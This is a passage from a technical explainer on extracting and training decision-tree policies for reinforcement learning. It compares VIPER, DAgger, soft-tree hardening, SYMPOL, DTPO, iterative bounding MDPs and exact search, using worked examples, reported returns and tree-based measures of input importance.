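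A two-state example with invented numbers shows what the weights do. The pole is almost upright in state A and about to fall in state B.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's action | left | right |
| Q-value of left | 100 | 10 |
| Q-value of right | 99 | 60 |
| Weight | 1 | 50 |
| Records | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records before resampling | 90% | 10% |
| Share of records after resampling | 15% | 85% |

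Suppose the tree has no splits left and states A and B end up in the same leaf. DAgger labels the leaf "left", which matches the teacher in 90 of the 100 records, but the other 10 each add a loss of 50, for a total of 500. VIPER labels it "right", which matches the teacher in only 10 records, but the 90 mistakes each add a loss of 1, for a total of 90. VIPER's fidelity is 10% compared with DAgger's 90%, yet its loss is more than four fifths lower. With one more split to separate A from B, both methods would get both states right and the weights would make no difference.

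The weights also affect which inputs appear near the top of the tree, and can by themselves make two trees from the same teacher begin with different inputs. CART measures impurity on the resampled records, so the first splits of a VIPER tree tend to use inputs that separate the teacher's actions in states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward. The first splits of a DAgger tree tend to use inputs that separate those actions in common states.

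Weighting a state by the loss from its worst action can overstate the state's importance when there are more than two actions. If three actions have Q-values of 100, 99 and 0, the state gets a weight of 100, even if the only mistake the tree is likely to make is choosing the second-best action, which would lower the expected return by 1.

### What the guarantee covers

With enough rounds, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, one of the students satisfies

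$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1),$$

where $J$ is again a cost, $\tilde O(1)$ ignores logarithmic factors, and $\varepsilon_N$ is now the weighted training loss of the best permitted policy. The number of rounds has to grow with $T^2\log(1/\delta)$ and with the square of the largest possible weighted loss.

This bound omits the factor $u$ in DAgger's bound, but the weights inside $\varepsilon_N$ still account for how much reward a mistake loses. If a student is accurate in the critical states, its bound grows linearly with $T$, however often it errs elsewhere. DAgger's bound for the same student can grow with $T^2$.

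Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two losses with a corridor. The teacher walks to the left end and steps through a door for a reward of $T$. The right end holds a slightly smaller reward, $T-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A student that always goes left matches the teacher until it reaches the door, but then misses the door and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher at every step but earns only $\alpha$ less. Counting disagreements ranks the first student higher, while the loss based on forgone reward ranks the second higher.

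The gap between the worst-case bound and the true difference in return can also be very large outside such constructions. Garrido-Merchán computed exact returns in a grid world with a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states. A rule list disagreed with a well-trained teacher on about 5% of state visits. A bound that assumes every disagreement does the maximum possible harm allowed the two returns to differ by about 990. Adding up the actual effect of each disagreement gave the true difference, which was 0.073 in the rule list's favour.

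However, the guarantee doesn't cover VIPER. The theorem applies to Q-DAgger, the general form of the algorithm, and requires a learner with a convex loss. Trees don't have a convex loss, so Bastani and colleagues describe fitting them with CART as a heuristic. The case for VIPER's trees therefore depends on how they perform.

### Sizes and returns

In four tasks the trees equalled their teachers or came close:

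| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three returns are the maximum possible. Toy Pong is a simplified game against a wall, and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot. The node counts include leaves, so the cart-pole tree is a single test with two outcomes. The cart-pole task lasted only 200 steps and also required moving the cart to the right. The half-cheetah tree reached 96% of its teacher's return, but it has nearly 10,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read as a whole.

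On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues also looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score, on a scale from −21 to 21. VIPER needed 31 nodes to reach 0, 127 to reach 20 and 769 to reach a perfect 21, so the last point made its tree about six times as large. DAgger needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same scores.

The Pong teacher received images, while the tree received numbers for the positions and motion of the ball and paddle. VIPER allows this because it needs only the teacher's action and Q-values for each state. But when the tree tests the ball's speed, it uses a number that the teacher never received. Such a test can describe what the teacher responds to, but not which parts of the image the teacher uses.

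VIPER also did much better than an older method, a form of fitted Q iteration that trains a tree policy without imitating a neural policy. On cart-pole, the older method reached a return of only 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

### Teachers without Q-values

VIPER suits teachers such as deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn a Q-value for every action and pick the action with the highest. Kohler and colleagues point out that two other popular kinds of teacher fit less well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns action probabilities but no Q-function. Soft actor-critic (SAC) works with continuous actions, such as the exact force on a robot's joint, so there is no finite list of actions to search for the lowest Q-value.

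For teachers that output probabilities, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-values with $\log \pi^*(s,a)$, the logarithm of the probability that the teacher takes action $a$. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards randomness, these logarithms differ between actions in the same way as suitably scaled Q-values. This may not hold for an ordinary PPO teacher. If it takes one of two actions with probability 0.99, the gap between the logarithms is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$; at 50–50 it is zero. The weight then measures the teacher's confidence in its choice, which can be high even when a different action would do little harm.

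When the teacher is a DQN, the tree's performance depends on how well DQN does on the task. Vos and Verwer compared VIPER with their own method, which trains trees directly on reward. VIPER did better where DQN beat PPO, as in the grid world Frozenlake, and worse where PPO beat DQN, as in a navigation task. By their estimate, VIPER also used about 4.7 million extra environment steps to extract a tree from an already trained teacher.

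### Does the weighting help?

VIPER's advantage over DAgger has been hard to reproduce in later work. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted trees of up to 64 nodes with and without VIPER's weighting. On Atari Pong, trees of equal size scored about the same on average, which they say contradicts the claim that weighting produces smaller trees. They give three possible reasons: their teachers may not have had well-estimated Q-values, their trees could also test the difference between two inputs, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited depth.

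The first reason seems strong for Pong, since the Atari teachers were PPO agents and the weights had to come from log-probabilities. It can't be the whole explanation, because on classic control tasks the weights made little difference to VIPER's own loss even with DQN teachers. Those tasks may be too easy for the weights to matter. If 16 nodes are enough to match the teacher, a tree doesn't have to get some states wrong to get others right.

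Garrido-Merchán ran the cleanest comparison, training both CART and VIPER trees inside the DAgger loop, so the main difference between them was VIPER's resampling. The two kinds of tree scored within about 2 points of each other on cart-pole, where the maximum is 500, and within about 1 point on Acrobot, with the CART trees slightly ahead on both. The teachers were again PPO agents.

In the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, however, the weighted method had the best average result on Atari games with DQN teachers, though that average includes students other than trees. Together, the results suggest that weighting helps when the teacher's Q-values are good and the tree is too small for the task. With a PPO teacher or an easy task, plain DAgger is simpler and seems to perform just as well. Weighting also doesn't guarantee the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies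 for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still not optimal for their size, and the next section describes a grid world in which imitation fails to find the best small tree.

### Copying from stored experience

DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher that can label new states and an environment in which half-trained students can fail safely. A trading firm or a hospital may have only a log of what the teacher did. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), a version of VIPER that weighted its data but learned only from the teacher's own Pong games scored −7.6, while standard VIPER scored 21.0 with the same limit on tree size and equivalent fidelity. The paper's own method also learned from teacher-collected data, but it used the teacher's advantages (how much better or worse each action is than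 the teacher's usual behaviour). It performed about as well as standard VIPER, so a log can be enough to train a good tree, at least in Pong.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents EXPLAIN, a method for logs in which each record holds a state, the teacher's action and the Q-values of all the actions. The student is a linear model that turns weighted sums of the inputs into action probabilities. It is not a tree, but the same problem arises for trees. Training raises the probability of actions with a high advantage and also pulls the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, with a setting that controls the balance between the two. If two actions are equally good, the advantage part doesn't penalise the student for choosing the one the teacher didn't.

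The method rests on a lower bound on how the student's return compares with the teacher's. With $J$ now standing for return, $\pi_I$ for the student and $\pi_E$ for the teacher,

$$J(\pi_I) - J(\pi_E) \ge \bar A - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2.$$

Here $\bar A$ is the advantage of the student's actions, weighted by how often the teacher visits each state. $D$ is the gap between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over the actions, in the state where that sum is largest. The bound holds for any student and teacher. It limits how much a given student can lose, but doesn't guarantee that training will find a student that loses little.

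The bound is also very loose in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but the factor in front of $D^2$ is 495,000. The penalty stays below 100 only if $D$ is less than about 0.014. If a deterministic tree and a deterministic teacher choose different actions in even one state, $D$ is 2 and the bound allows a loss of almost 2 million. $D$ also covers states that are missing from the log, which are the states where a cloned policy performs badly. The theory explains why the training objective has two parts, but it doesn't usefully limit how much return a deterministic tree can lose.

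Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first was a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent. With logs of 3 to 10 episodes, adding the advantage gave higher and steadier returns than cloning alone. In mountain car, where small errors do little damage, cloning alone was sufficient. The third task was trading a financial instrument, with boosted trees as the teacher. Most inputs had high importance scores in the teacher, but the student reduced to a rule using only two: buy when the volume of buy orders at the best price exceeds the volume of sell orders, and sell short when it is smaller. The rule made a profit in a simulation without transaction costs.

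## Training a tree policy on the reward itself

A tree that imitates a teacher also copies choices that make no difference to the return, and a small tree may be unable to represent them. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) shows this in a grid world of four cells. The agent starts in each cell with equal probability and can move left, right, up or down. Once it reaches the goal in the bottom right cell, it stays there and earns 1 at every further step, whatever action it takes. The other cells give no reward.

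The agent observes its horizontal position $x$ and its vertical position $y$, each of which is either 0.5 or 1.5. One test is enough to solve the task:

```
x ≤ 1 ?
├─ yes: move right
└─ no:  move down
```

From the top left cell, this tree moves the agent right and then down into the goal, and from the other two cells it takes one move. No policy is faster. With a discount factor of 0.99, the tree's return averages 99.0 over the four starting cells.

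Kohler and colleagues trained teachers for this task with Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and the teachers consistently became optimal. But every action in the goal cell is equally good, so the teacher's action there depends on how the program breaks ties. When the program took the first action on the list, the most common teacher moved left there. This didn't reduce the teacher's reward, but it meant that the teacher used three different actions, and a tree of depth 1 has only two leaves.

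Suppose the teacher moves right in both left-hand cells, down in the top right cell and left in the goal. The best tree matches the teacher in three of the four cells. A second tree, which moves right when $x \le 1$ and left otherwise, also matches it in three, differing only in the top right cell. The teacher spends nearly all its time in the goal, so the second tree matches more of its records. But if the second tree starts in either of the top cells, it moves back and forth between them forever, and its return averages 49.75, about half the maximum.

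When the program broke ties between actions at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree. In theory, tie-breaking in a state where all actions are equally good should not affect VIPER, because it gives that state a weight of zero. Yet Kohler and colleagues got fewer optimal trees from teachers that broke ties by taking the first action on the list, presumably because Q-learning's estimates for the actions in the goal cell were not exactly equal.

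Training the tree on the reward itself removes this problem, because the action in the goal cell does not affect the return. However, such a tree is much harder to train.

### Soft trees and what hardening removes

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the result. This calculation provides almost no guidance for training a tree. Moving a threshold from 0.020 to 0.021 leaves the action unchanged in nearly every state and switches it abruptly in a few. The choice of which input to test isn't a numerical parameter, so an algorithm can't adjust it in small steps.

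A soft tree gets round this by sending each state down both branches at once. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, give each node the function

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}},$$

where $\beta$ holds one weight per input, $\varphi$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the split is. One branch counts with weight $\mu(x)$ and the other with $1-\mu(x)$. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the tree's output is the weighted average of its leaves. Every part of this formula changes smoothly, so PPO can train the tree as it would train a network.

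The oblique cart-pole rule from the first section, which pushes right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, can be made soft with $\alpha = 10$. For a pole that leans right by 0.05 and swings left at 0.3, the weighted sum is −0.15 and $\mu$ is about 0.18. The policy therefore pushes right with a probability of about 18% and left with about 82%.

A soft tree is even harder to read than other oblique trees, because every leaf contributes to every decision. Silva and colleagues harden the tree after training. At each node they keep only the input with the largest weight and divide the threshold by that weight, and at each leaf they keep only the most probable action. In the cart-pole example, the rule becomes "push right if $\theta > 0$". It no longer uses the angular velocity, and the hardened tree pushes right in the state where the soft tree mostly pushed left.

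Hardening can also mislead a reader about which input matters. If the angle were in degrees and the angular velocity stayed in radians per second, the same soft rule would have a weight of about 0.05 on the angle and 1 on the angular velocity, so the hardened node would test the angular velocity instead of the angle. Unless the inputs are on a common scale, the input that a hardened node tests may depend on the units.

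How much return this loses varies a great deal from task to task:

| Task | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Neural network | Cloned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 66.3 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | 87.7 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −86.7 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 | −3.0 |

In the wildfire task, two simulated drones follow two spreading fires, and in the StarCraft II task, three units hunt for enemies. The last column gives scores for trees that Silva and colleagues fitted with scikit-learn to the actions of the best model for each task. The hardened trees scored higher than these cloned trees on every task and higher than the network at tracking wildfires. In LunarLander, the soft tree scored slightly higher than the network, but hardening it into a readable tree lowered its score by about 186 points. A soft tree's score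 is therefore poor evidence of how well a readable tree can perform.

Silva and colleagues also compared ways of training soft trees, using a row of four states with a reward in the middle two. The best policy moves right in the first two states and left in the others, so the threshold should be 2.5. They started the tree at its best setting and calculated where training would push the threshold. Under Q-learning, the updates stopped at five different thresholds, only one of which was 2.5. Under a policy gradient method, which directly raises the probability of actions that turn out well, they stopped only at about 2.47. This result comes from one tiny example and may not hold generally, but most later work on training trees by gradient has also used policy gradients.

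Hardening gave worse results in a later test. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, used a refined version of the method. Hardening reduced the return from 500 to 128 in cart-pole and from −295 to −1,343 in Pendulum, where a motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there. Their soft cart-pole tree had a depth of 7, and so up to 127 nodes to harden, while the trees of Silva and colleagues had at most 32 leaves. This may explain part of the difference on cart-pole, since more nodes give hardening more chances to introduce errors.

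### SYMPOL: a hard tree with borrowed gradients

Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, keeps the tree hard throughout training, so it needs no conversion afterwards. Suppose a node compares a pole angle of 0.05 with a threshold of 0.02. SYMPOL passes the difference of 0.03 through an S-shaped curve like the one above, which gives 0.507. A soft tree would send the state 51% down one branch and 49% down the other, but SYMPOL rounds 0.507 to 1 and sends the state entirely down the first branch.

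Rounding has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm ignores it when calculating parameter updates and uses the slope of the curve instead. This method is called a straight-through gradient. The algorithm also uses it to learn which input each node should test. Each node keeps a score and a threshold for every input but tests only the input with the highest score. The gradient reaches all the scores, so a node can switch from testing the angle to testing the cart's position if the position's score becomes the highest.

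The gradient is only an approximation, and trees react badly to mistakes. If a node near the top switches to another input, many states end up in different leaves, whose actions the algorithm chose for other states. Marton and colleagues deal with this in three ways:

- Between updates the agent collects more and more experience, doubling the amount in stages up to 128 times the starting amount. The batches behind each gradient grow at the same rate. Small batches early on leave room for exploration, and large ones later keep the tree steady.
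- Only the policy is a tree. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training, and nobody needs it once training ends.
- A mild pull towards zero on the scores and leaf values stops any input or action from building up a lead that later experience can't overturn.

They removed each of these in turn and averaged the results over five control tasks, on a scale where the best version of the method scores about 1. The full method scored 0.99. Without the pull towards zero it scored 0.87, without growing experience 0.60, and without growing batches 0.37. When the value estimator had the same tree form as the policy, the score fell to 0.08. Training a readable policy thus seems to require several components that are not themselves readable, although the finished tree does not use them when it acts.

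The returns below are averages over five training runs with five test episodes each. The cloned trees and VIPER trees have a maximum depth of 8, and VIPER doesn't apply to the two tasks with continuous actions.

| Task | SYMPOL | Hardened soft tree | Cloned tree | VIPER | Soft tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 480 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −205 | −75 | −75 | −77 | −72 |
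| LunarLander | −57 | −221 | −150 | −169 | −124 | 241 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 94 | −10 | 96 | – | −4 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −854 | – | −310 | −191 |
| Empty-Random | 0.964 | 0.662 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.966 | 0.963 |
| DoorKey | 0.959 | 0.654 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.959 | 0.963 |
| LavaGap, size 5 | 0.951 | 0.262 | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.839 | 0.951 |
| LavaGap, size 7 | 0.953 | 0.381 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.953 | 0.760 |
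| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

The last five tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles in which the agent has to reach a goal past walls, doors or lava. Their inputs are categories, such as whether the square ahead holds lava, and a tree can test these with single questions. SYMPOL equalled or nearly equalled the network on four of them and clearly beat it on the larger lava puzzle. (On DistShift, reading the tree also revealed that the agent had learned the wrong goal, a case that a later section covers.)

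Results on the control tasks vary more. SYMPOL matched the network on cart-pole and mountain car, came close on Acrobot and fell clearly short on Pendulum. In LunarLander it earned −57 against the network's 241. Landing depends on several speeds and angles at once, which axis-aligned splits handle badly. But the soft tree, which can combine inputs freely, did even worse than SYMPOL here and far worse than the soft tree of Silva and colleagues, so training is also part of the problem.

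SYMPOL's lead over imitation looks largest in LunarLander and Pendulum, but the comparison is not entirely fair to imitation. Marton and colleagues describe their cloned trees as a version of DAgger, although the procedure in their appendix is behaviour cloning, because it fits a tree to 25 recorded episodes of the network. Garrido-Merchán's rule lists, which were trained with DAgger, scored 155 in LunarLander. Those lists were a different kind of model and not necessarily as small, but imitation can clearly do better in that task than it does in the table.

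The stronger argument for SYMPOL is that it does this with few nodes. Once tests whose results were already determined by earlier tests had been removed, its trees for the control tasks averaged 50.5 nodes, including leaves, compared with 291.6 for the cloned trees of depth 8. Cloned trees of a size comparable to SYMPOL's, 60.3 nodes, scored 446 on cart-pole and −1,251 on Pendulum. Training SYMPOL took about as long as training a neural network, around 30 seconds for a million steps on the faster simulators.

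### DTPO: growing a new tree every round

SYMPOL fixes the shape of the tree in advance and adjusts the contents of its nodes. Vos and Verwer's method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), grows a whole new tree in every round. This lets it use the ordinary greedy algorithm for regression trees, which predict numbers (here, action probabilities) instead of classes.

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
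2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action it took, with the help of a neural network that estimates state values.
3. For each recorded state, move the tree's action probabilities a little in the direction that the gradient favours.
4. Grow a new regression tree that predicts these adjusted probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,500 rounds. Every tenth round, test a copy that always takes the most probable action, and return the best copy at the end.

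The gradient in step 3 goes through the probabilities, not the tree, so the tree doesn't need to be differentiable. Suppose the current tree pushes left or right with equal probability in some state, and a push to the left there had an advantage of 1. A gradient step of size 1 for that state alone raises the target probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.73. If a similar state has a target of 0.27 and the new tree puts both states in one leaf, the leaf predicts 0.5 again. The tree improves only where it can find a test that separates states where left is better from states where right is better.

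DTPO replaces the whole tree each round, so it loses any earlier information that the latest batch doesn't contain. A neural network retains what it learned earlier in its parameters and can learn from small batches, but DTPO needs 10,000 steps per round, or 50,000 in harder tasks. The advantage of replacing the tree is that DTPO can change the test at the root at any time. Older methods that grew a tree during reinforcement learning couldn't revise a split once they had made it.

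Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree and three training runs per task. VIPER had the higher average return on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though several of the differences are within the noise of three runs. The large gaps mostly reflect the quality of VIPER's DQN teacher. In Navigation3D, where the agent must cross a grid full of dangerous cells, the teacher and VIPER both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3. On the largest Frozenlake map, DTPO reached the goal in only 15% of episodes and VIPER in 62%. PPO, the network method closest to DTPO, reached it in 1%, so the problem is probably how policy gradients explore, not the tree.

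On cart-pole, DTPO averaged 493.75, about the same as PPO's 492.62, while VIPER averaged 367. On a discrete version of Pendulum, DTPO earned only −628, against −207 for VIPER and −149 for PPO. Training on the reward doesn't guarantee a better tree, even though the reward is the right thing to optimize. The search can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, and a good teacher helps VIPER get past such policies.

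### Asking a question as an action

Both methods need special techniques because the policy is a tree. Topin and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the task so that an ordinary network can learn it and still produce a tree. Their iterative bounding MDP adds actions that test the inputs. Each test gives a fixed reward $\zeta$, positive or negative, and leaves the state of the original task unchanged. The policy receives only the upper and lower bounds established by its tests, not the inputs themselves. Taking an action from the original task resets all the bounds.

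In the four-cell grid world, an agent that starts in the top left cell might go through these steps:

| Step | Actual position ($x$, $y$) | Bounds the policy receives | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 1.5 | $x$ in 0–2, $y$ in 0–2 | ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
| 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | $x$ in 0–1, $y$ in 0–2 | move right | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | $x$ in 0–2, $y$ in 0–2 | ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
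| 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | $x$ in 1–2, $y$ in 0–2 | move down | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5, 0.5 | $x$ in 0–2, $y$ in 0–2 | ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
| 5 | 1.5, 0.5 | $x$ in 1–2, $y$ in 0–2 | move down | 1 |

Each question corresponds to an internal node and each real action to a leaf. To write down the tree, one gives the policy the widest bounds and notes its action. If the action is a question, one works out the bounds for "yes" and for "no" and repeats this with each. Here this yields the depth-1 tree from the start of the section. The network that learned the policy is then no longer needed, because the tree is guaranteed to reproduce its behaviour exactly, which distillation does not guarantee.

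Topin and colleagues designed a driving task, PotholeWorld, to show when training on the reward should beat imitation. A car travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. One lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit, and in the other two each pothole subtracts 5 from the reward. The ideal policy weaves between the two higher-reward lanes, which takes a large tree. A small tree can't encode the positions of all the potholes and does better by staying in the safe lane for part of the way. VIPER's trees copied the weaving at every size and hit potholes, while the trees trained on the reward used the safe lane where necessary and got more reward at the same depth.

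In another of their tasks, making an item from other items, the best version of their method achieved the same return as VIPER with an average tree depth of 3.9, compared with about 6 for VIPER. VIPER reproduced distinctions in the network's policy that the task didn't require. The smaller tree shows more clearly which inputs the task requires.

### Acting on partial knowledge

These results proved hard to repeat. Topin and colleagues reported average returns between 198.7 and 200 for three learning algorithms, using trees of depth 2 on cart-pole with 200 steps. Kohler and colleagues re-ran two of the algorithms, training each 20 times for every combination of settings. With the best settings, the DQN version averaged 53 and the PPO version averaged 139. Some runs produced good trees, with returns of up to 160 and 175, but the most common trees were useless and always took the same action.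 Imitation produced nearly the same tree every time, with a typical return of 185.

The original paper left out some details, such as how it enforced the depth limit, so Kohler and colleagues had to try several possibilities. They also didn't re-run the third algorithm, which had given Topin and colleagues their best results. That algorithm looks up similar past situations instead of training a network. The re-run shows that the method is fragile, but the original numbers may still be right.

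Kohler and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that the policy sees only part of the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, unlike an ordinary one, the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, and part of the state stays hidden. An iterative bounding MDP fits this definition when the policy receives only the bounds, because the bounds are then the observation and the actual inputs are hidden. A good agent in such a setting would normally remember its past observations and actions, but a tree can't, since it starts again from the root at every step. Learning a tree this way therefore amounts to learning a deterministic policy without memory for a partially observable problem.

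Researchers had studied that problem since the 1990s and shown that finding the best such policy is NP-hard even when every transition and reward is known. The best policy without memory may also have to act at random. In the grid world, a policy that ignores its position and moves right or down with equal probability reaches the goal quickly from anywhere and earns about 98. The depth-1 tree earns about 74 when the reward for a question is 0.5, because every second step is a question instead of a move. An algorithm that allows random actions can therefore earn more by learning the random policy, which is not a tree.

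Q-learning has a different problem, because it normally relies on the value of a state under good play being a fixed target, and here the target changes with the policy. The widest bounds apply in all four cells, so the value of moving down at that point is an average over the cells where the agent might be. That average depends on how often the policy puts the agent in each cell, so improving the policy elsewhere can change the estimate.

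Topin and colleagues had already reduced this problem by training a second Q-function that receives the full state. It supplies the targets during training, but the policy doesn't use it afterwards. Kohler and colleagues identify this as asymmetric reinforcement learning, a technique that other researchers developed for partially observable problems. They tested several algorithms with and without it.

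They first varied the reward for asking a question between 0 and 1, a range in which the depth-1 tree is best, and trained each algorithm 100 times at every value. Most runs produced a tree with no questions, which repeats one action forever and so never reaches the goal from half of the cells. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning found the depth-1 tree more often, but not reliably. They then fixed the reward at 0.5 and tried many combinations of learning rates and other settings. Q-learning found the depth-1 tree in 3% of runs, compared with 50% for finding the best ordinary policy in the same grid world.

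Those percentages average over good and bad settings, so even the ordinary four-cell problem comes out at only 50%. With its best settings, asymmetric Q-learning found the tree in all ten runs. But someone with a real task doesn't know the best tree in advance and can't easily tell which settings have worked. A million training steps is also a lot for a tree with a single test.

The test may also have set a harder problem than the original method does. Topin and colleagues gave questions their own discount factor, close to 1, so asking hardly reduced the value of later rewards. A small penalty per question is then enough to keep trees short. Kohler and colleagues discount questions like any other step, so they had to reward the agent for asking. With a reward of 0.5 per question, asking forever gives a return of 50, slightly more than the 49.75 from the best tree that asks no questions, so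 the search has one more bad policy it can settle on.

Their control experiment is good evidence that hidden information is the main cause. They turned a small classification problem into a task where the next case appears at random, whatever the agent did before. The bounds then contain everything useful for the next decision, so the problem is fully observable, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. But random transitions also make the task easier because no action has lasting consequences, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the cause.

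Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome partial observability "seems like a bad research direction". They recommend either imitation or trees whose shape is fixed in advance, such as SYMPOL's. That advice fits the returns reported so far, but imitation can miss the best small tree, as their grid world shows, and a tree of fixed shape may be too small for the task or larger than a reader would like.

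### Exact methods

Unlike the methods above, Vos and Verwer's earlier method, from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, can prove that no tree of the same size does better than the one it finds, as long as the environment is fully known. It expresses the choice of tree as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers (here, for instance, which input a node tests). A standard solver then finds the tree with the highest return for its size.

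Training a tree policy on the reward with a linear program requires a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them. Such a list is available for a small grid or a card game, but usually not for a robot or a video game. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2025) add in *In Search of Trees* that environments governed by differential equations or trigonometric functions may not fit into a linear program. The motion of a pendulum, for example, involves a sine.

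Their own method needs only a simulator that always gives the same result from the same state and actions. The user supplies a list of permitted tests, one or more starting states and a limit on the size of the tree. The algorithm searches the possible trees for the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps or keeps the system in the desired state for longest. If several trees are equally good, it picks the smallest.

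The number of candidates is the obstacle. With $P$ permitted tests, $A$ actions and a fixed shape with $n$ internal nodes, there are up to

$$P^n \cdot A^{n+1}$$

trees. If cart-pole had ten thresholds for each of its four inputs, $P$ would be 40 and $A$ would be 2. A tree with one test could then take 160 forms, a tree with three tests about a million, and a tree with seven tests about 42 trillion. Doubling the number of thresholds would multiply the last figure by 128.

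Demirović and colleagues use the results of earlier runs to avoid running most of these trees. Suppose a tree tests whether an input is at least 1, and the smallest value that passed the test during its run was 2.4. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change the result of any test, so the run would be identical and the algorithm can skip that tree. In a tree with several nodes, one such observation can rule out many combinations. The algorithm also stops a run as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one found so far. If one tree swings the pendulum up in 50 steps, the algorithm simulates each later tree for at most 50 steps.

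Skipping trees in this way can shorten the search by orders of magnitude without losing the best tree, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of nodes and thresholds. The tree is also guaranteed to be optimal only for the chosen thresholds and starting states. A tree that is optimal from ten starting angles may drop the pole from an eleventh, and the search cannot choose a threshold of 0.02 if the list contains only 0 and 0.05.

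## Reading the important inputs from a tree

Several methods measure how much each input matters in a decision tree, and they can give opposite rankings because they measure different things. The table below shows the results of five of them on the 100-case tree from the section on fitting. That tree tests $x_1$ at the root and $x_2$ on both branches below it, and outputs Left when the two inputs match and Right when they differ.

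| Measure | Question it answers | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | How near the root does the tree test the input? | root | second level |
| Number of splits | How many nodes test the input? | 1 | 2 |
| Impurity importance | How much do splits on the input reduce the mixing of labels? | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does shuffling the input's values cost? | 0.50 | 0.32 |
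| Average size of SHAP value | How far does learning the input's value move the output? | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Three of the measures rank $x_1$ first and two rank $x_2$ first, although the rule treats the two inputs alike. All five describe only the tree and may not hold for a network that the tree imitates.

### Position and number of splits

The quickest way to find the important inputs is to look at the top of the tree. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, write that an input's influence in a single tree corresponds directly to its position. The small cart-pole tree from the first section is a counterexample. Its root tests the pole's angular velocity, but this test affects the action only when the pole is within 0.02 radians (about one degree) of upright, because both branches lead to the same action when the pole leans further.

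In a tree grown by CART, the root shows which input best separated the labels on its own. An input's position reveals little about inputs that work in combination, and when several inputs separate the labels almost equally well, the root can change from one sample of the data to the next.

Counting the splits on each input is no more reliable as a measure of importance. A split near the root may sort a thousand cases and one near the bottom only five, yet each adds one to the count. The count also depends on the shape of the decision boundary. When the rule uses a weighted sum of two inputs, the boundary is a slanted line, and the tree can use dozens of splits on those inputs to approximate it in steps, while an equally important on/off input needs only one.

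### Impurity importance

Impurity importance corrects the count by asking what each split achieved. It adds up the reduction in impurity from every split on an input and weights each split by the share of cases that reach it:

$$I(j) = \sum_{t \text{ tests } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\bigl(H_t - G_t\bigr).$$

The sum runs over the nodes $t$ that test input $j$. Of the $n$ cases, $n_t$ reach node $t$, and $H_t$ and $G_t$ are the impurities before and after the split there. Software usually divides the scores by their total so they add up to 1.

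In the 100-case tree, all the cases reach the root, where the split on $x_1$ lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, so $x_1$ scores 0.18. Each of the two nodes that test $x_2$ receives half the cases and lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0, which contributes 0.16, so $x_2$ scores 0.32. As shares of the total, $x_1$ gets 36% and $x_2$ gets 64%.

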